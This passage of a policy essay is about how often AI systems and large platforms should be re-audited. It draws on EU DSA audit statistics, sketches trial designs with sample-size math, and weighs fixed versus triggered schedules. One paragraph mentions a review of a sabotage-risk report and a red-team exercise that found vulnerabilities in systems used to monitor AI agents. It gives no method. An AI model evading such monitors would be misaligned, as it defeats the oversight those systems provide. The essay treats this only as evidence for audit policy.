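The largest set of repeat audits comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. The audits cover companies' services as a whole, including the AI that recommends and removes posts. The auditors give an opinion on each legal duty.

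KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. The share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%, and the share of fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. However, the share of platforms with a negative overall opinion barely changed, from 84% to 83%. KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

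The second round covered 23 services instead of 19, including four that were being audited for the first time. The newcomers alone can't explain the fall in negative opinions. If every service had the same number of opinions and the newcomers had no negative ones, the other 19 would still have averaged about 7% negative. New codes of conduct also widened the scope of the audits, which would tend to produce more findings. Some problems persisted. In the second round, 43% of the reports gave a negative opinion on the platform's duty to promptly tell people what it had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision.

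Changing auditors can also improve the figures. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes the case of X, formerly Twitter. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on how the company assessed and reduced risks to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing an ongoing European Commission investigation, and replaced FTI with BDO. In the second round, BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. KPMG records no negative opinions on individual duties for X that year.

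KPMG's three percentages add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose a platform has 100 duties and 10 negative opinions. If a new auditor reaches no conclusion on five of those ten, the share of negative opinions falls to 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, even though the platform has fixed nothing. X was unusual in changing auditors, since 17 of the 19 services in both rounds kept theirs.

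Even a real improvement in these opinions might not mean fewer incidents. According to Albert, the first auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks, and their recommendations on those duties were mostly about procedures. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also points to benchmarks that the platforms had set for themselves. A platform could earn a better opinion by improving its paperwork or choosing an easier benchmark. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the platforms' own risk reports from the two rounds and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to elections.

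In all these repeat audits, researchers measured test results or compliance. Only the face analysis studies included companies that had not been audited.

| Systems and rounds | Outcome | Same test? | Unaudited comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis, 2017 and 2018 | Test scores | Yes | Two companies, second round only |
| Face analysis, 2020 (*Saving Face*) | Test scores | No, more tasks | One company |
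| Four AI models, August and September 2024 (AlgorithmWatch) | Blocked questions, inaccurate answers | Similar questions, different election | No |
| ChatGPT and Google AI, 2025 and 2026 (States United Democracy Center) | Inaccurate answers | No, fewer states and new settings | No |
| Large EU platforms, 2024 and 2025 (KPMG) | Auditors' opinions | No, wider scope and four new services | No |

The EU audits may soon allow a better comparison. Platforms published a third round of reports in late 2026, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that covers several years. Researchers could use it to see whether compliance improved less after the second audit than after the first. The yearly audits will also extend to ChatGPT, which the European Commission brought under the rules for very large search engines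 in August. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives the end of December as the deadline for compliance.

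## Testing the question on AI systems and deciding when to audit again

None of the repeat audits of AI systems described so far counted incidents after both a first and a second audit. A randomised trial could do this if it included enough systems. Until someone runs one, regulators and developers have to rely on weaker evidence to decide when to audit again.

### A trial with four groups

Researchers would first need to choose whether one system means a model, a product built on a model, or one organisation's deployment of that product. There are only a few dozen frontier models and far more deployments, but deployments that run the same model share its repairs. The choice should depend on what the auditors examine. If they examine a business's own filters, documents and tools, most repairs stay within that business, and the deployment is a sensible unit. If they examine the model, the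 researchers should assign whole models to audits and add up the incidents across each model's deployments.

Researchers also have to settle on a definition of an incident before the first audit. They could start with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The serious incidents it covers include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure. These are rare, so a trial might add a more common harm, such as a customer losing money because a chatbot misquoted a contract. The people who classify incidents shouldn't know which systems had an audit, and they should search equally hard for incidents in every group.

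The trial itself would have three steps:

1. Pick half of the systems at random and audit them.
2. A year later, pick half of the audited systems and half of the unaudited ones at random, and audit all of these with the same methods.
3. Count incidents in every group over the following year.

The later audit is a second audit for some systems and a first audit for others. In this invented example, the effect of the earlier audit has worn off by the time of the later one:

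| Earlier audit | Later audit | Incident risk in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4% |
| No | Yes | 3% |
| Yes | No | 4% |
| Yes | Yes | 3.5% |

The first audit cuts incident risk by 25% (first two rows), and the second cuts it by 12.5% (last two rows). Both effects were measured in the same year, so an industry-wide improvement in models can't make one audit look better than the other.

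Developers should learn of an audit only shortly before it starts, because those who know a year ahead may prepare for it. If developers retire the systems with the worst reports from the first audit, the trial will measure the second audit's effect only on the systems that remain.

### How many systems the trial needs

The number of systems needed in each of two groups is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

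where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' risks. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The squared term comes to 7.85.

To detect a fall in risk from 4% to 3%, the calculation is:

- 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0675
- (0.04 − 0.03)² = 0.0001
- 7.85 × 0.0675 / 0.0001 ≈ 5,300 systems per group

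That is enough to show that an audit works, but not to show that a second audit works less well than the first. For that, the researchers have to compare two differences. The formula becomes

*n* = 7.85 × Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / *D*²,

where the sum covers all four groups and *D* is the gap between the two effects. In the example, the first audit lowers risk by 1 percentage point and the second by 0.5, so *D* is 0.005:

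- 0.0384 + 0.0291 + 0.0384 + 0.0338 = 0.1397
- 7.85 × 0.1397 / 0.000025 ≈ 44,000 systems per group

The four groups together need about 176,000 systems. Each group is roughly eight times as large as before, because halving the difference quadruples the number required, and four groups contribute about twice as much chance variation as two.

If the first audit's effect lasts, the systems that had it start the second year with a 3% risk of an incident instead of 4%. A second audit that removed the same share of risk would prevent fewer incidents, so the researchers should compare percentage reductions. A similar calculation using logarithms gives a sample size of about 42,000 systems per group.

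The trial would also require about 176,000 audits, since one group has two and another has none. At $200,000 each, the invented price from earlier, they would cost $35 billion. Automated audits at $100 each would cost $17.6 million. A trial of this size could therefore test automated audits, but not audits in which experts spend weeks with a developer.

Studying a more common kind of incident would require far fewer systems. If the risks in the table were ten times as high, ranging from 30% to 40%, about 2,900 systems per group would be enough. But second audits might work differently for rare and serious incidents, so the result might not apply to them.

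### What a few dozen frontier models can show

If two groups of 20 frontier models had incident risks of 4% and 3%, the researchers would expect 0.8 incidents in the first group and 0.6 in the second. In about a quarter of such trials, neither group would have any incidents. Even if audits prevented every incident, the researchers would need roughly 200 models per group to detect the effect reliably. A trial that counts only serious incidents at frontier models therefore can't show whether a first audit reduces risk, let alone whether a second reduces it less.

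Near misses, such as a harmful action that a safeguard stopped, are more frequent. If every model had the same underlying rate and near misses occurred independently, about 1,500 a year in the unaudited group (for example, 150 from each of ten models) would be enough to distinguish a 25% cut from a 12.5% cut.

But models differ, and counting more near misses per model doesn't remove that problem. With unlimited near misses, the number of models needed in each group is about

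*k* = 7.85 × 4*s*² / 0.154²,

where *s* is the typical difference between models' rates, as a share of the average, and 0.154 is the gap between the two effects on a logarithmic scale. If *s* is 50%, *k* is about 330. Researchers could reduce *s* by using each model's past record to predict its later rate. If their predictions were typically within 10%, 14 models per group would do, or 56 in total. That is close to the number of frontier models, but such accurate predictions seem unlikely when developers update their models so often.

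Near-miss counts can also be misleading. If an audit leads a developer to install a filter that stops more harmful actions before they reach users, incidents would fall but near misses would rise. Better record-keeping after an audit would also raise the near-miss count. Researchers would need to check that near misses and incidents rise and fall together, since the workplace studies showed that violations and injuries may not.

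Large numbers of deployments don't necessarily solve the problem either. When researchers assign whole models to audits, they have to multiply the required number of deployments by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of deployments per model and *ρ* measures how strongly incidents at deployments of the same model go together. With 1,000 deployments per model and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the multiplier is 11. The trial would then need about 484,000 deployments in each group, which means 484 models.

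Researchers can avoid the multiplier by assigning audits separately to deployments of the same model, because the model's faults then affect all groups equally. But repairs to the model also affect all groups equally, so this version of the trial would miss most of the benefit of finding a fault in the model. It could still measure the effect of second audits on the filters, documents and tools that belong to one deployment.

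### When no system may go unaudited

A regulator may be unwilling to leave systems unaudited for the sake of a trial. Researchers can still randomise other features of the second audit:

| Randomised feature | What the trial measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Effect of a second audit now rather than later | The comparison ends when the later group has its audit |
| Timing, such as 6 or 24 months after the first | How the gap changes the second audit's effect | A longer gap also brings more updates |
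| Depth, such as a fix check or a full audit | What a new examination adds to checking repairs | No estimate of the full audit's total effect |
| Risk area, such as hacking or medical advice | Effect on the area that auditors examine again | Repairs in one area may change the other |
| Auditor, either the same or a new one | Whether a change of auditor helps | Neither may be better than no second audit |

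Auditing systems in random order is the closest substitute for having an unaudited group, but the comparison is less precise when the later group waits only a short time. With a six-month wait, the two groups' risks are about 2% and 1.5%, instead of 4% and 3% with a full year. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 10,800 systems per group, twice as many as with a full year.

Randomising the risk area helps when models are scarce, because each model serves as its own comparison. The auditors might re-examine hacking in half of the models and medical advice in the other half. But if a developer responded by retraining the whole model, incidents could fall in both areas, and the audit would look less effective than it was.

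To compare second audits with first ones, researchers would have to randomise first audits in the same way. They could do this with newly released systems, for example by drawing lots to decide which ones to audit first.

### A rule for auditing again

Without a trial, a developer or regulator can still compare costs and benefits. Another audit is worth its cost if

*R* × *e* × *T* × *L* > *C*,

where *R* is the system's current number of incidents a year, *e* the share that the audit would prevent, *T* the number of years the effect lasts, *L* the average loss per incident and *C* the cost of the audit and the repairs. The formula for the manhole inspections chose one cycle for the whole grid, whereas this rule treats each system separately.

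Passing this test isn't enough when auditors are scarce, because auditing another system might prevent more incidents. Suppose one system has been audited and still has 6 incidents a year, while another has never been audited and has 2. A second audit of the first system would prevent 20% of its incidents for a year, or 1.2, while a first audit of the other would prevent 50%, or 1. If both audits cost the same and the incidents are equally bad, the second audit is the better choice even though it removes a much smaller share of the risk. That holds as long as it prevents more than 17% of the first system's incidents.

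For frontier models, *L* may depend mostly on events that have never happened. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $10 billion disaster is an expected loss of $1 million a year, as much as ten incidents a year that cost $100,000 each. No feasible trial could show whether a second audit reduces such a risk. Whoever decides whether to audit again then has to judge which faults could lead to a disaster and whether the auditors could find them.

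The best next step also depends on why another audit would achieve little. If the first auditors have found most of what their methods can detect, the developer should change the auditor or the scope. One sign of this is that repeating the same audit finds almost nothing while users or other testers keep reporting new faults.

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks later it described another assessment, with a different scope, in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Another review of the sabotage report would have been unlikely to find these vulnerabilities, though nobody knows whether it would have found as much overall.

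Delaying another audit makes sense if the first audit's repairs still work, the system has hardly changed and people use it in the same way. A major update is a reason to audit again. The auditors can then focus on what changed and re-run the old tests to check that the earlier repairs still work.

If the developer hasn't repaired the faults in the first report, the money for a second audit may be better spent on engineers to fix them. Suppose 40 reported faults remain, each causing 0.1 incidents a year, and $200,000 would pay for repairs to 20 of them. Those repairs would prevent 2 incidents a year. A second audit would be a better use of the money only if it was likely to find something far more dangerous.

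### What current rules and proposals require

The European code requires risk reports to be updated both on a schedule and after certain events. Developers who sign it prepare a report on each covered model's risks before release, and for their most capable models they must send an updated report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. They must also update a report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. This could be new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, or better testing methods. If a developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish any required update to the report before releasing the change.

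These updates may not be second audits, because the developer writes the report and can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Outside evaluators normally take part in the underlying tests, but the developer can go without them if it can't find qualified ones, or if the model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed. The six-month requirement lapses if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

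A small update may not trigger a new report, but it still counts as a change when the six months are up. A developer therefore can't avoid review indefinitely by changing a model gradually, unless the model qualifies for another exemption. The six-month requirement doesn't apply to an older model that is no longer among the developer's most capable, even if millions of people still use it.

Under another provision, developers agree not to train their models on outside evaluators' test questions, or on the models' answers to them, without permission. This could keep repeated tests useful because it makes preparing a model for a re-run harder, although a developer could still write similar questions of its own.

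The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Unlike the code's six-monthly updates, the EU's yearly platform audits take place whether or not anything has changed.

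Company frameworks have mostly focused on the release of new models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) cites OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as examples of policies that focus on testing before public release, and argues that such testing is not enough. A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public can, and the model could cause harm during that time.

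Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits suitable for a company's oversight structures and stable infrastructure, but see a case for auditing models and fast-changing safeguards every six months or every quarter. Internal auditors in other industries also vary the interval by risk, typically reviewing high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. After an unexpected problem, a limited review could be ready in six to eight weeks.

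Some US states are starting to create the institutions and collect the information that repeat audits need. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and lets government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, adds that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. New California laws also create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Together, a registry and good incident reports would make it much easier to study which audits work.

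Several proposals from 2026 would bring auditors back more often:

- The Great American AI Act, a federal bill from June, would require half-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI developers and their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
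- California's ASSURE Act, introduced in December, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies, as Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

Auditors who work inside a company could examine an update as soon as engineers propose it, instead of waiting for the next visit. They could also check repairs without starting a new audit. But a permanent team may keep missing the same faults, and may become less independent as its members get to know the staff. Rotating the auditors would reduce both problems, but the new auditors would know less about the company.

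### Fixed dates or triggers

How often a system needs an audit depends on how quickly its risk rises. Suppose the incident rate climbs steadily after an audit, by *g* incidents a year for each year that passes, and the next audit removes the whole increase. With *Y* years between audits, the average cost per year is

*C* / *Y* + *L* × *g* × *Y* / 2,

where the first term pays for audits and the second is the loss from the extra incidents. The cost is lowest when

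*Y* = √(2*C* / (*L* × *g*)).

If an audit costs $200,000, an incident costs $100,000 and *g* is 4, the best interval is one year and the total cost is $400,000 a year. An interval of either six months or two years would cost $500,000 a year. If the risk rose four times as fast, the best interval would be six months.

In this example, an interval twice or half as long as the ideal raises the total cost by only 25%, so a single fixed interval for many systems may be good enough. Fixed dates also let auditors and developers plan their work, and the developer can't avoid an audit by calling a large change minor. They also cover gradual changes that no one would treat as a reason for an audit, such as users slowly finding new ways around a safeguard.

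The example's weakness is that it assumes a steady climb, while AI systems often change in jumps. If a bad update arrives at a random time during the year, a yearly audit will find it six months later on average, whereas an audit before the update's release could prevent all its incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days. At that pace, a developer would release about three models between yearly audits.

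More frequent fixed audits would shorten the delay, but they take staff away from other safety work. Gomez and colleagues describe the interviews, document requests and follow-up that each audit involves, and warn of "assurance fatigue" when audits come too often. If the system hasn't changed, much of this effort will go into confirming what is already known.

Triggered audits focus on what has changed, but someone has to decide which changes count. A developer launching a product has a reason to call an update minor or split it into smaller ones. A trigger based on releases also puts auditors under time pressure. The European code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model tests, which is a long delay for a developer racing its competitors. Regulators could reduce the pressure by requiring advance notice of major updates, but they would still depend on the developer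 to give it.

Incident triggers also prompt an audit only after harm has occurred, and they may discourage developers from reporting incidents. Under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the incident can still oblige the developer to redo its risk assessment. Near-miss triggers would prompt audits earlier, although developers can hide near misses more easily than deaths or major cyberattacks.

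Auditing the systems with the highest expected losses avoids some of these problems, because a regulator can consider the number of users and the possible severity of harm as well as recent changes. But this requires good data, and a developer who knows the formula may try to keep a system just below the cutoff. Randomly auditing some low-ranked systems would make that riskier for the developer and show whether the ranking had missed dangerous systems.

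The best schedule probably sets a maximum interval between audits and adds earlier ones after major changes or serious incidents. The European code already schedules its risk reports this way. Regulators could improve on it by choosing the date of each routine audit at random, for example between six and 12 months after the last. Developers would find it harder to prepare for a particular week, and researchers could compare systems randomly assigned early dates with those assigned late ones.
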